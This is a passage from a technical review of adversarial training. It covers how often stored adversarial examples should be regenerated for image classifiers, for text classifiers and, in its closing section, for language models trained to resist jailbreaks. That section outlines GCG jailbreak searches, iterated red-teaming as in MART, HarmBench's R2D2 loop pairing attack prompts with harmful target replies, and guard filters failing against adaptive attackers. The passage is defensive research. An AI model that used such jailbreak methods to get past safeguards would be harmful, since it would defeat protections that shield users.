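If early examples have so little effect on the finished model, a developer might not need them at all. Gupta and colleagues left them out by training on clean images first and switching to fresh PGD examples when the loss on clean images leveled off. They call this delayed adversarial training.

| Network and dataset | Robust accuracy, PGD throughout | Robust accuracy, delayed | Hours, PGD throughout | Hours, delayed |
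|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 48.5% | 49.7% | 14.7 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 37.0% | 40.4% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 15.2% | 15.2% | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 14.2% | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Delaying the attack cut training time by 36% to 47% without reducing robust accuracy. The WideResNet's advantage also held under PGD-100, where it scored 47.4% against 46.5%. But when Gupta and colleagues delayed the attack until after the learning rate had dropped, both clean and robust accuracy fell, probably because the updates were then too small for the model to adapt.

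These results fit Wang and colleagues' finding that example quality matters most late in training, but they don't show that stale examples are harmless early on. The early phase used clean images, which can't mislead the model the way an outdated perturbation can, and every adversarial example after the switch was fresh.

### How well examples transfer between neighbouring epochs

Zheng and colleagues looked at much shorter gaps. They adversarially trained a target model and saved its weights at the end of each of the three preceding epochs. They used these saved versions as source models, generating PGD-20 examples against each one and testing the examples on the target. For comparison, they did the same with three models trained the same way from different random seeds.

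They define two ratios:

- Error rate transferability is the number of adversarial examples that the source model misclassifies, divided by the number that the target model misclassifies.
- Loss transferability is the loss that the examples cause on the source model, divided by the loss that the same examples cause on the target model.

For all three preceding epochs, both ratios were above 0.93, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The models from different seeds had lower ratios.

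The definitions seem to invert the ratio. Suppose 500 of 1,000 examples fool the source model, and the target model misclassifies 400 of those and no others. The ratio as defined is 500/400 = 1.25, and it would rise if fewer examples fooled the target. But Zheng and colleagues treat a higher ratio as better transfer, so they probably divided the target's figure by the source's, which here gives 400/500 = 0.8.

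On that reading, the target misclassified at least 93% as many examples as the source did. The paper's CIFAR-10 model trained with PGD-10 misclassified about 53% of PGD-20 examples. A 7% relative loss of strength would lower that to about 49%, a gap of less than four points, which would be small in the three-way test.

The ratios are weak evidence of what happens when a model trains on stored examples, because the target had trained on fresh examples and couldn't have fit the ones in the test. With periodic generation, it would already have trained on each stored example several times. The ratios also compare the target with the source, not with a fresh attack on the target, so they can't show how much stronger a new example would be.

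Zheng and colleagues also don't say which epoch the target came from. The epoch matters because, according to them, weights change drastically early in training, and perturbations from early epochs "tend to be useless" later. Their training method, ATTA, keeps updating old perturbations with new attack steps, but on CIFAR-10 it still discards them every ten epochs.

### Why the two results agree

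The two experiments seem to conflict only if we measure the examples' age in epochs. The bound on the gradient error grows with the learning rate times the number of updates, so a better measure weights each epoch by its learning rate relative to the starting rate. If training starts at 0.1, an epoch at 0.01 counts as a tenth of an epoch.

Gupta and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs, then 0.01 for five, 0.001 for 45 and 0.0001 for the last five. Weighted by learning rate, the final 55 epochs are equivalent to 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.005 = 0.955 epochs at the starting rate. Zheng and colleagues give a CIFAR-10 schedule of 0.1 for 30 epochs, 0.01 for five and 0.001 for five. The table is based on the assumption that they also used this schedule for the transfer measurement.

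| Examples made after | Model tested after | Epochs apart | Equivalent epochs at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 50 (Gupta and colleagues) | Epoch 155 | 105 | 51 |
| Epoch 100 (Gupta and colleagues) | Epoch 155 | 55 | 0.96 |
| Epoch 27 (Zheng and colleagues, if the target was from epoch 30) | Epoch 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Epoch 37 (Zheng and colleagues, if the target was the final model) | Epoch 40 | 3 | 0.03 |

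Examples made after the first learning-rate cut can stay strong for dozens of epochs because the weights hardly move. For examples made at epoch 50, the weights could change more than 50 times as much. The high transfer ratios are unsurprising if the target was the final model, but would be more impressive if the target was the model from epoch 30.

This measure is approximate because it assumes gradients of constant length. It also doesn't fully explain why the examples became stronger so suddenly at the first cut, since the remaining total falls only from 0.96 to 0.86 between epochs 100 and 101. Robust accuracy also jumped at that point, which suggests that the model changed a lot in a few small updates. Examples made just before a cut may therefore go stale unusually quickly.

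The two experiments suggest that stored examples keep most of their strength for a few epochs when the weights change little, and lose it over long gaps or at high learning rates. Neither experiment shows how much robustness a model loses when its examples are regenerated every five epochs instead of every two.

### Experiments that vary the refresh interval

Answering that question requires an experiment that changes only the refresh interval. No such study seems to exist for deep image classifiers trained with PGD, even among work from 2025 and 2026. Balcan and colleagues varied the number of updates per attack, but only for linear classifiers.

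*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* compares the two extremes, never refreshing the examples and generating new ones at every step, on census records. Its small neural network did even worse with fixed examples than the logistic regression did. At ε = 0.3, the network's balanced accuracy under a fresh attack was 4.45% with fixed examples and 74.20% with examples made during training. On clean data, the network with fixed examples did slightly better, at 78.61% against 77.53%, so testing only on clean data would have missed the failure.

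*Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) uses a second network to generate the starting point for each FGSM attack, and updates that network once every k updates of the classifier. On CIFAR-10, robustness improved as k rose from 1 to 20, then fell slightly as k rose further to 40. A slightly outdated attacker can evidently be good enough, but 20 updates are only about a twentieth of an epoch with minibatches of 128, and the method doesn't reuse stored examples.

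The closest match comes from text classification. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) trained BERT, a language model, with one-step perturbations of its word embeddings. They generated new perturbations every one, two or three epochs and reused them in between. With an interval of one, the program generated each perturbation just before using it. With an interval of three, it reused perturbations that were up to about two epochs old.

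They then attacked each finished model with BERT-Attack, which replaces words in the text. The table shows accuracy on 800 test texts from each dataset.

| Dataset | Every epoch | Every 2 epochs | Every 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 55.1% | 50.0% | 43.1% |
| AGNEWS (news topics) | 48.0% | 48.5% | 47.8% |
| QNLI (question and answer pairs) | 33.0% | 33.9% | 32.5% |

On IMDB, refreshing every three epochs instead of every epoch lowered robustness by 12 points under one attack and about seven under two others. The choice of test texts can't explain drops this large, but Yang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. On AGNEWS and QNLI, the differences under BERT-Attack are small enough to be noise. They estimate that refreshing every three epochs cut training time by a third.

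Staleness may not explain the whole drop in robust accuracy on IMDB. Robust accuracy also fell slightly when Yang and colleagues trained beyond 30 epochs with new perturbations every epoch, and they suspect the perturbations had become too similar. Reusing a perturbation reduces variety even more.

In their IMDB experiments, between 77% and 97% of the values in a perturbation kept the same sign from one epoch to the next. In a linear model with weights of equal size, a stored perturbation with 77% of its signs still correct would keep 77% − 23% = 54% of its effect, and one with 97% correct would keep 94%. The actual drop in effect may be smaller, because the signs most likely to flip are those where the gradient is close to zero and the perturbation matters least.

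## Choosing how often to regenerate and what to keep

Refreshing stored examples less often saves computation, but each further increase in the interval saves less, while the examples keep getting older. With the computation needed to refresh every ten epochs, a developer can instead take one new attack step on every image in every epoch, starting from the image's old perturbation. This method has much stronger experimental support than training on the old examples unchanged.

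### What each schedule costs

An epoch of ordinary training takes one forward and backward pass over the whole training set, and each attack step adds another. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate that training on fresh K-step examples takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. If the program attacks the training set only every k epochs, each epoch takes an average of 1 + K/k passes.

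The table uses a ten-step attack, with ages for CIFAR-10 and minibatches of 128.

| Schedule | Attack passes per epoch | Total cost per epoch | Greatest age, in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh examples at every training step | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Whole set regenerated at the start of each epoch | 10 | 11 | 390 |
| Whole set regenerated every 5 epochs | 2 | 3 | 1,954 |
| Whole set regenerated every 10 epochs | 1 | 2 | 3,909 |
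| One warm-started step at every training step | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, the starting perturbation is about an epoch old, but the new attack step uses the current weights.

Regenerating the whole set at the start of each epoch takes as much compute as generating examples at every step, and the examples are older when the model trains on them. It makes sense only if the developer has spare hardware that can attack many images in parallel.

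Refreshing stored examples every five epochs instead of always using fresh ones saves eight of the 11 units. Refreshing every ten epochs saves only one more unit and doubles the maximum age of the stored examples. Never refreshing them again would save just one unit beyond that.

### Old perturbations as starting points

An old perturbation can be a good starting point for a new attack even when it is poor training data. Training on it directly leaves in place the parts that now point the wrong way. A new attack step uses the gradient at the current weights, so it starts to correct those parts and keeps the rest.

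The earlier linear classifier with four weights shows when this helps. The limit ε was 0.1, and the stored perturbation lowered every input by 0.1. Suppose the new attack takes a single step of 0.05. The table shows how much each perturbation reduces the margin for two possible sets of current weights.

| Current weights | Stored perturbation, unchanged | One step from the stored perturbation | One step from the clean image | Worst perturbation |
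|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 3, −1) | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (2, −2, 3, −1) | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The warm start is clearly better when only the last weight has changed sign, but starting from the clean image is slightly better when two weights have. For a linear classifier and a step of ε/2, the warm start is better as long as the flipped weights make up less than a third of the total size of the weights.

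A neural network's loss is curved, so an attack on it must take several small steps, and a good starting point saves some of them. An attack on a linear classifier doesn't need a warm start, because one full-sized step from the clean image finds the worst perturbation.

### How ATTA carries perturbations over

Zheng and colleagues built their method, ATTA, on this idea after measuring transfer ratios above 0.93 between neighbouring epochs. In simplified form, it works like this on CIFAR-10:

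```
D ← a padded copy of every training image
for epoch e = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    for each minibatch of clean images x, with their stored versions s in D:
        if e is a multiple of 10:
            s ← x + small random noise
        T ← a random crop and flip for each image
        x′ ← attack(θ, start at T(s), stay within ε of T(x))
        θ ← update(θ, x′)
        s ← x + the new perturbation, with T undone
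```

Each stored image keeps its perturbation from the previous epoch. The attack continues from there against the current weights, and the model trains on the result. The perturbation limit always applies to the distance from the clean image, so the perturbation can't keep growing.

The lines with T handle data augmentation, which means random changes to training images that add variety. On CIFAR-10, the program pads each side of the image by four pixels, crops a random 32 by 32 window and sometimes flips it. That gives 81 windows and two orientations, so an image has about a 1 in 162 chance of looking the same in the next epoch. ATTA therefore records each crop and flip, reverses them on the new perturbation and stores the result on the padded image. The next crop then cuts the image and its perturbation together.

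The reset every ten epochs discards perturbations that started when the model was very different, but it also weakens the examples for a while. ATTA-1, the version with one attack step per epoch, moves each pixel value by 0.015 per step. The limit is 0.031, so its perturbations are only about half the permitted size in the first epoch after a reset.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how attack strength builds up when adversarial examples are carried from one epoch to the next. On CIFAR-10, taking one step per epoch for ten epochs reached the same loss as an ordinary 12-step attack. On MNIST, one step per epoch for 40 epochs matched a 35-step attack.

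The effect of the starting point is clearest in the MNIST training results. PGD-1 and ATTA-1 both take one attack step per image in each epoch, but PGD-1 starts from the original image every time, while ATTA-1 starts from the adversarial example stored in the previous epoch. The PGD-1 network had 15.82% robust accuracy under PGD-40, and the ATTA-1 network had 96.31%. Training with a 40-step attack gave 96.21% and took 3,933 seconds, compared with 297 seconds for ATTA-1.

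On MNIST, Zheng and colleagues used no augmentation and never reset the perturbations. Each step was 0.01 and the limit was 0.3, so the perturbations took about 30 of the 60 epochs to reach full size.

### How much of ATTA's gain comes from reuse

The CIFAR-10 results also looked impressive in 2019. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under PGD-20.

| Training | Minutes | PGD-20 | Clean |
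|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 435 | 22.30% | 93.18% |
| PGD-10 | 2,027 | 47.07% | 87.49% |
| ATTA-1 | 134 | 50.96% | 85.71% |
| ATTA-3 | 267 | 52.56% | 85.44% |
| ATTA-10 | 690 | 54.33% | 83.80% |

ATTA-1 appears to be 15 times as fast as PGD-10 and almost four points more robust, but the two may not have trained for the same number of epochs. The ATTA networks trained for 40 epochs. The PGD networks used the code and settings that the PGD authors recommended, and Zheng and colleagues don't say how many epochs that was.

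We can separate the two effects using ATTA-10. It takes ten attack steps per image, like PGD-10, so an epoch should take about as long. But the full run took 690 minutes instead of 2,027, and that factor of 2.9 must come mostly from shorter training or faster code. Going from ten steps to one then cut the time by another factor of 5.1, close to the 5.5 expected from the cost table, so warm starts account for a roughly fivefold saving.

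The gain in robust accuracy may also come partly from the shorter run. ATTA's training ended ten epochs after the first cut in the learning rate, and networks can lose robustness if they train for much longer after that. Gupta and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost 3.6 points that way. The network trained with PGD-10 might have scored higher if its training had stopped earlier.

ATTA's own runs are easier to compare because they share the same code and length. In those runs, cutting the attack from ten steps to one lowered robust accuracy by 3.4 points. Zheng and colleagues also tried TRADES, a training method that penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images. With it, ATTA-1 reached 54.50% robust accuracy and PGD-10 reached 56.6%. Warm starts seem to recover most, but not all, of the robustness that a shorter attack loses.

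Undoing the augmentation makes a large difference. ATTA-1's robust accuracy fell from 50.96% to 42.55% when Zheng and colleagues kept the random crops and flips but didn't reverse them on the stored perturbations. Its clean accuracy rose to 91.65%, as one would expect if the training examples had become weaker. Turning augmentation off instead lowered robust accuracy to 41.64%.

The attack also needs a stable target. The usual TRADES attack pushes the model's output away from its output on the clean image, which changes during training, so ATTA's attack pushes it away from the correct label instead. With TRADES training, the fixed target gave 54.50% robust accuracy, compared with 52.08% for the moving one.

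All these figures probably overstate robustness, because the test attack was too weak. ATTA-1's accuracy fell to 49.56% with steps of a quarter of ε, and to 48.48% with 20 restarts. The C&W test was clearly too weak, because ATTA-10 scored 75.37% under it but only 63.49% under FGSM, which takes a single step.

ATTA-1's evaluation predates AutoAttack. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, networks trained with PGD, free adversarial training or reused perturbations scored two to six points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. A similar drop would put ATTA-1's accuracy under AutoAttack at about 45% to 49%.

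### Replaying each minibatch

Free adversarial training, the method that Shafahi and colleagues proposed, removes the separate attack passes altogether. The backward pass that updates the weights can also give the gradient for the image at almost no extra cost, and the method uses this gradient to attack:

```
δ ← 0
for each minibatch B:
    repeat m times:
        run one forward and backward pass on B + δ
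        update θ with the gradient for the weights
        δ ← δ + ε · sign(gradient for the images), cut back to the limit
```

Each pass gives only one attack step, so the program replays every minibatch m times in a row. It also divides the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total number of updates the same as in ordinary training.

Every example in this method is one update behind, because the program computes the image gradient before it updates the weights and uses the new perturbation afterwards. When a new minibatch arrives, the first perturbation also comes from different images, which affects one update in eight when m = 8.

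Shafahi and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training tolerated this well.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With eight replays of each minibatch (m = 8), the method matched PGD-7 in about a seventh of the time, and five runs gave very similar results. Increasing m up to 8 made the examples stronger, but clean accuracy kept falling with more replays, probably because the model saw fewer different minibatches in the same amount of training.

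Later comparisons are less favourable to free adversarial training. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it reached 44.34% accuracy under AutoAttack in 1,979 seconds. Plain PGD training took 6,954 seconds to reach 44.33%, but PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% in nearly the same time. The 50.49% is probably the fairer comparison, because Pan and Yao write that they averaged the weights for every method. On Tiny-ImageNet, free adversarial training scored 13.51% and PGD training with averaged weights scored 19.77%.

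Zheng and colleagues compared ATTA with free adversarial training on ImageNet at ε = 2/255. The two were about equally robust to PGD-100, with 43.51% accuracy for ATTA with two steps per epoch and 43.40% for free adversarial training. Free adversarial training had higher clean accuracy, at 64.44% compared with 60.70% for ATTA.

### Spreading one attack over several epochs

A program can save each image's adversarial example and continue the attack from it in the next epoch, instead of replaying a minibatch. In *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) take one attack step per image in each epoch, starting from the previous epoch's result. On CIFAR-10, each step is half of ε, and the method restarts from the clean images every ten epochs.

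This is nearly the same schedule as ATTA-1's, although Liu and colleagues don't describe undoing augmentation. They chose large steps so that perturbations would reach full size soon after each reset. They had found that an iterative attack's intermediate examples already cause most of the errors that its final ones do. On CIFAR-10, examples from about the seventh step caused around 90% as many errors in adversarially trained networks as those from the 30th.

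They compared their method with training on fresh examples from an iterative attack, which started at the clean image and took seven steps on CIFAR-10. The test attack took 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on the other two datasets, one of which was Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, one step per epoch | Robust accuracy, full attack | Seconds, one step per epoch | Seconds, full attack |
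|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.55% | 93.83% | 293 | 867 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 65.93% | 69.71% | 391 | 1,159 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.69% | 46.77% | 26,692 | 111,373 |

On CIFAR-10, spreading the attack cut training time by 76%, close to the 75% that the training-time formula predicts for a seven-step attack, but lowered robust accuracy by three points. This result is more modest than ATTA's headline result, but the accuracy loss is close to the 3.4-point gap between ATTA-1 and ATTA-10.

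Liu and colleagues' own implementation of free adversarial training reached 38.68% on CIFAR-10 but only 1.56% on MNIST, where it still classified 95.94% of FGSM examples correctly. They blame the MNIST result on the full-sized attack steps, which tend to put every pixel value at one of a few positions. Wong and colleagues explained the collapse of their FGSM-trained models in much the same way.

### Reused perturbations in newer fast training

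Warm starts have also made one-step training more reliable. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tracked how often the training examples still fooled the model. With plain FGSM, this success rate and robust accuracy both collapsed at about epoch 20. A random start delayed the collapse until about epoch 74. A two-step attack avoided it for all 110 epochs, which suggested that FGSM needed an already adversarial starting point.

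Jia and colleagues took that starting point from earlier perturbations, so it needed no extra gradient. They also added a penalty that keeps the model's outputs similar at the old and new perturbations. The table compares three sources for the starting point on CIFAR-10. Each run took 73 minutes.

| Starting perturbation | Clean | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
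| From the previous minibatch | 83.15% | 47.47% | 47.17% |
| From the same image, one epoch earlier | 82.75% | 47.94% | 46.83% |
| From the same image, built up over all epochs | 81.72% | 49.00% | 49.00% |

For the last row, the program keeps a running sum of the signs of each image's past gradients, giving older gradients less weight. It uses the signs of that sum to move the starting point, so a single misleading gradient has less influence.

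In the top two rows, a perturbation from the previous minibatch worked almost as well as the image's own perturbation from one epoch earlier, even though it belongs to different images and can't carry over anything about the current image's weak points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from starting away from the clean image in a typical adversarial direction, or from the added penalty. Only the longer history gave a clearer gain.

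This approach still does well in Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, which does not include ATTA. The table compares it with a method that starts from universal perturbations, which many images share, and with PGD training that uses averaged weights.

| Training | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, seconds | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from each image's past perturbations | 49.89% | 2,647 | 19.55% | 18.57 GB |
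| FGSM from universal perturbations | 49.44% | 2,552 | 18.90% | 4.58 GB |
| Fresh PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 7,027 | 19.77% | 4.56 GB |

One-step training that started from past perturbations came within 0.6 points of PGD on CIFAR-10 and took 38% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, it needed four times as much graphics memory. Universal perturbations need almost none of that extra memory and lower robust accuracy by less than one point, which again suggests that a warm start doesn't have to come from the same image.

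No method from 2025 or 2026 seems to train on stored examples without updating them, and recent work has focused on making fresh one-step attacks reliable. *SORA*, for example, starts every attack from a new random point and adjusts the step size. It measures how well the gradient at the start of the attack predicts the gradient at the end, then shortens the next step if they disagree or allows a longer one if they agree.

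A drop in the cosine similarity between the same two gradients can be an early sign of catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* tracks this similarity with almost no extra computation, because training already computes both gradients. In one FGSM run, the similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. A developer who relies on one-step attacks with warm starts could monitor the similarity too.

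### Replacing an attack when it stops working

A developer can also refresh an attack when it fails instead of on a fixed schedule. Baluja and Fischer (2017) proposed this in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, where they trained separate neural networks to turn an image into an adversarial example in one forward pass. Such a generator takes time to train, but it can then attack any number of images with little computation per image.

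Their proposed schedule has three parts:

1. Train several generators against a saved version of the classifier, each aiming at a different wrong label.
2. Replace part of every minibatch with their output, but keep only examples that still fool the current classifier and look close enough to the original.
3. When a generator stops producing successful examples, train a new one that aims at another randomly chosen label.

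They expected this to be practical because training a generator for a large ImageNet classifier took hours, while training the classifier took weeks. They didn't test the schedule.

Another experiment suggests that generators could go stale quickly. A set of MNIST generators made the classifier they had trained against give the intended wrong label 82.5% of the time, but succeeded only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time against four other classifiers. Even for the classifier with the same design but different starting weights, the rate was only 15.7%. Two saved versions from the same training run would be much more alike than these classifiers, so the drop between them should be smaller.

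The success check is also useful for stored perturbations. The program already computes the loss on each stored example during training, so it can use that loss to identify the ones that no longer work. It still needs the three-way test to tell whether those examples are stale or the model has become robust.

### What the most robust models do

The highest robust accuracies come from much larger training runs than any of these. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, whose robust accuracies ranged from 43.21% for Wong and colleagues' one-step model to 70.69%. The leaderboard's best entry in *VanillaBench* reaches 75.28%.

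These figures are not comparable with the roughly 50% in Pan and Yao's benchmark, which uses a small network and bans extra data. According to Pan and Yao, leading entries increasingly train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Such models usually appear to be trained with a fresh attack at every step. For instance, when Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness grows with scale, they counted the compute for a ten-step attack in every update.

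Stored perturbations would be of little use in a run with 100 million CIFAR-sized images. Keeping one for each image takes 307 gigabytes, even at one byte per value. A warm start also requires the same image to come back while its old perturbation is still useful, and a run that large may show each image only a few times.

### A rule for choosing

The basic schedule should depend on how many gradient steps the attack needs. If one or two are enough, the developer should generate fresh examples at every training step and store nothing, or only starting points. If the attack needs about ten steps and the budget doesn't allow 11 units per epoch, the developer can use one to three warm-started steps, which take two to four units. In that case, the program should undo the augmentation, and it should reset the perturbations about every ten epochs.

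Regenerating examples periodically makes sense only when each attack takes a lot of compute and can't continue from an old perturbation. Regenerating every five epochs then cuts attack compute by 80%, and regenerating every ten cuts it by 90%.

But even one epoch can be too long to keep adversarial examples. In *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Bhat, Tsipras and Madry (2019) trained a network on MNIST adversarial examples that had each been generated a fixed number of updates earlier. Robust accuracy stayed at about 90% for delays of up to 32 updates, then dropped to about 5% at longer ones. An epoch had about 430 updates, so the safe delay was less than a tenth of an epoch.

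In Bhat and colleagues' runs, the network trained on each delayed example only once, so repeated use can't explain the failure. The network kept adapting to attacks that were already out of date, and the attacks then moved in cycles. One network with a delay of 64 updates recovered, but only about halfway through a run five times as long as usual. Bhat and colleagues used a single random seed and one small network, so the limit of 32 may not hold elsewhere.

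The developer should base the first guess for the interval on the learning rate. While the rate is high, the developer should refresh the examples as often as the budget allows, and at least once per epoch. Delayed adversarial training uses clean images in this early phase, so it uses only one unit of compute per epoch until it switches to adversarial examples. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, the earlier bound on gradient error allows an interval up to ten times as long. The developer should still refresh right after the cut, since examples from just before it may go stale suddenly.

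After that, the three-way test can adjust the interval:

```
at each check, on 1,000 held-out images:
    if fresh accuracy − strong accuracy > 10 points:
        use a better training attack
    else if stored accuracy − fresh accuracy > 5 points:
        regenerate now and halve the interval
    else if that gap stayed below 2 points for a whole interval:
        double the interval, up to 10 epochs
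```

Nobody has tested these thresholds together. The five-point threshold exceeds the usual sampling error with 1,000 images, and the ten-point threshold exceeds the usual gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack. With a ten-step attack on CIFAR-10, each check of fresh accuracy takes 0.2 units of compute, so the program can run several per epoch while the learning rate is high.

If the gap exceeds five points within a small fraction of an epoch, as it might have in Bhat and colleagues' runs, regenerating the stored examples often enough to keep them useful will exceed the compute budget. The developer should then switch to an attack that needs less compute and run it at every training step.

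## Regenerating examples for text classifiers and language models

Periodic generation makes more sense for text than for images, because attacks on text are much slower. Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixel values can, so an attack has to try replacements and check the effect of each one. If a text has N words and each has M possible substitutes, there are (M + 1)ᴺ − 1 altered versions. A 20-word text with five substitutes for each word has about 3.7 quadrillion.

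No attack can check every possible change to a text, and even a limited search takes a lot of compute. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) estimate that generating one adversarial example can take up to tens of thousands of forward passes. PGD-10 needs only ten. People also write some adversarial texts, but they can't write new ones between two training steps.

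### Attacks that replace words

TextFooler, a widely used attack on text classifiers, deletes each word in turn to measure how much the model's confidence drops. It then replaces the most important words with synonyms, one at a time, until the model's answer changes. A second neural network compares the new text with the original, and the attack rejects any replacement that changes the meaning too much.

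Yoo and Qi built a faster attack, A2T, which ranks the words with a single gradient and uses a smaller network to compare meanings. On 1,000 IMDB film reviews, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds and A2T took 5,988. At those speeds, attacking their 20,000 training reviews once would take four days with TextFooler and 33 hours with A2T.

Memory is another obstacle. According to Yoo and Qi, the attack's extra networks and the classifier being trained don't fit together on one graphics card, so they run the attack before each epoch instead of before each minibatch. This is a refresh interval of one epoch, or k = 1 in the notation used for images.

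The model trains for one epoch on clean text and three on a mixture of clean and adversarial text. Before each of the three mixed epochs, the program shuffles the training set and attacks texts until it has enough adversarial examples to equal 20% of the set. The model trains on each batch of adversarial examples for only one epoch, so it never sees one more than an epoch old.

The program skips failed attacks, so as the model improves, it has to attack more texts to collect the same number of examples. Against the finished IMDB classifier, A2T succeeded on 12.7% of test texts. At that rate, attacking the whole training set would give about 2,500 examples instead of the intended 4,000.

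TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on text models, lets the developer choose the interval k through a setting called attack_epoch_interval, which defaults to 1 according to the *Training API Reference*. A default run lasts three epochs, the first on clean text only. Setting k to 2 would halve the attack's computation, but the program would generate adversarial examples only once during the run.

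Yoo and Qi varied the share of the training set that the program attacked, and 20% gave the most robust model of the shares they tried. They didn't vary k, but they tested their adversarially trained BERT classifier on 1,000 old adversarial examples that had fooled an ordinarily trained BERT. The table compares the results on these old examples with those on fresh TextFooler attacks.

| Dataset | Old TextFooler examples classified correctly | Fresh TextFooler success, ordinary training | Fresh TextFooler success, A2T training |
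|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94.0% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 87.2% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 57.6% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 42.0% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

On IMDB, the classifier resisted almost all of the old examples, but fresh attacks succeeded two-thirds of the time. On Yelp, it classified 87% of the old examples correctly, but fresh attacks worked slightly better than they had before adversarial training.

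More frequent refreshing probably wouldn't close this gap. Training on A2T examples had cut the success rate of fresh A2T attacks on IMDB from 42.9% to 12.7%, but the classifier was still weak against a different attack. In the three-way test, this corresponds to a weak training attack.

### Examples written by people

People can find errors that a synonym search would miss. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowd workers to write adversarial examples for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Each writer received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. Writers saw the model's probabilities after each try, and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds.

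Other workers then checked the label of every statement that had fooled the model. Across all rounds, the model's label differed from the writer's on 18.5% of statements, but the checkers confirmed only 9.5% of all statements as model errors. Each confirmed error took an average of 283 seconds.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the old and new examples together, and writers attacked that model next. The table shows a BERT model's accuracy as its training data grew. Random guessing would be 33% accurate.

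| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two earlier datasets | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| The same, plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

The zero is by design, because each test set contains only statements that the target model for that round misclassified, and the target in round 1 was this BERT model. The later targets were groups of models based on RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT.

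Training on examples from round 1 raised accuracy by 44 points on round 1's test set, but by less than 4 points on round 2's and by half a point on round 3's. Later rounds didn't undo the earlier gains, probably because all the old examples stayed in the training data.

The targets also became harder to fool. On Wikipedia passages, the share of confirmed errors fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 6.9% in round 3, and the average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 7.4. Part of this change must come from the switch to RoBERTa. Round 3 also had about six times as many training examples as round 1 and used new kinds of text. To isolate the value of updating the target, Nie and colleagues would have needed a second group of writers who kept attacking the first model.

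### Fixed and updated attack prompts

Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, write text instead of choosing a label. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply anyway. Researchers usually measure a model's resistance by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, so lower is better.

Stored prompts can be as misleading as stored images. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested a guard, a filter that screens a chatbot's conversations, and found that a fixed jailbreak attack almost never succeeded against it, but when the attacker could revise its prompts after each failure, the guard failed in about one episode in three.

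One early remedy was to update the prompts in rounds. In *MART* (2023), one language model writes attack prompts for another, which then trains to resist them, and the cycle repeats against the updated model. After several rounds, harmful replies had fallen by 84.7% according to an automatic scoring model but by only 53.7% according to human raters, which suggests that automatic scores can overstate the benefit of such training.

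Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, went further and updated the prompts at every training step. They used GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text that makes a chosen harmful reply as likely as possible. With a model of seven billion weights, GCG needs about 20 minutes on one graphics card to make a single prompt. Their training method, R2D2, avoids starting each search from scratch:

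```
P ← 180 attack prompts, each paired with a harmful target reply
for each of 500 training steps:
    R ← 8 prompts chosen at random from P
    improve R with 5 GCG steps on the current model, and store the result in P
    θ ← update(θ, R and some ordinary conversations)
    after every 50 steps: reset 20% of the prompts in P
```

The update uses three losses. For each attack prompt x, with p as the probability the model gives to a reply, two of them are:

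−log(1 − p(harmful reply given x))

−log p(refusal given x)

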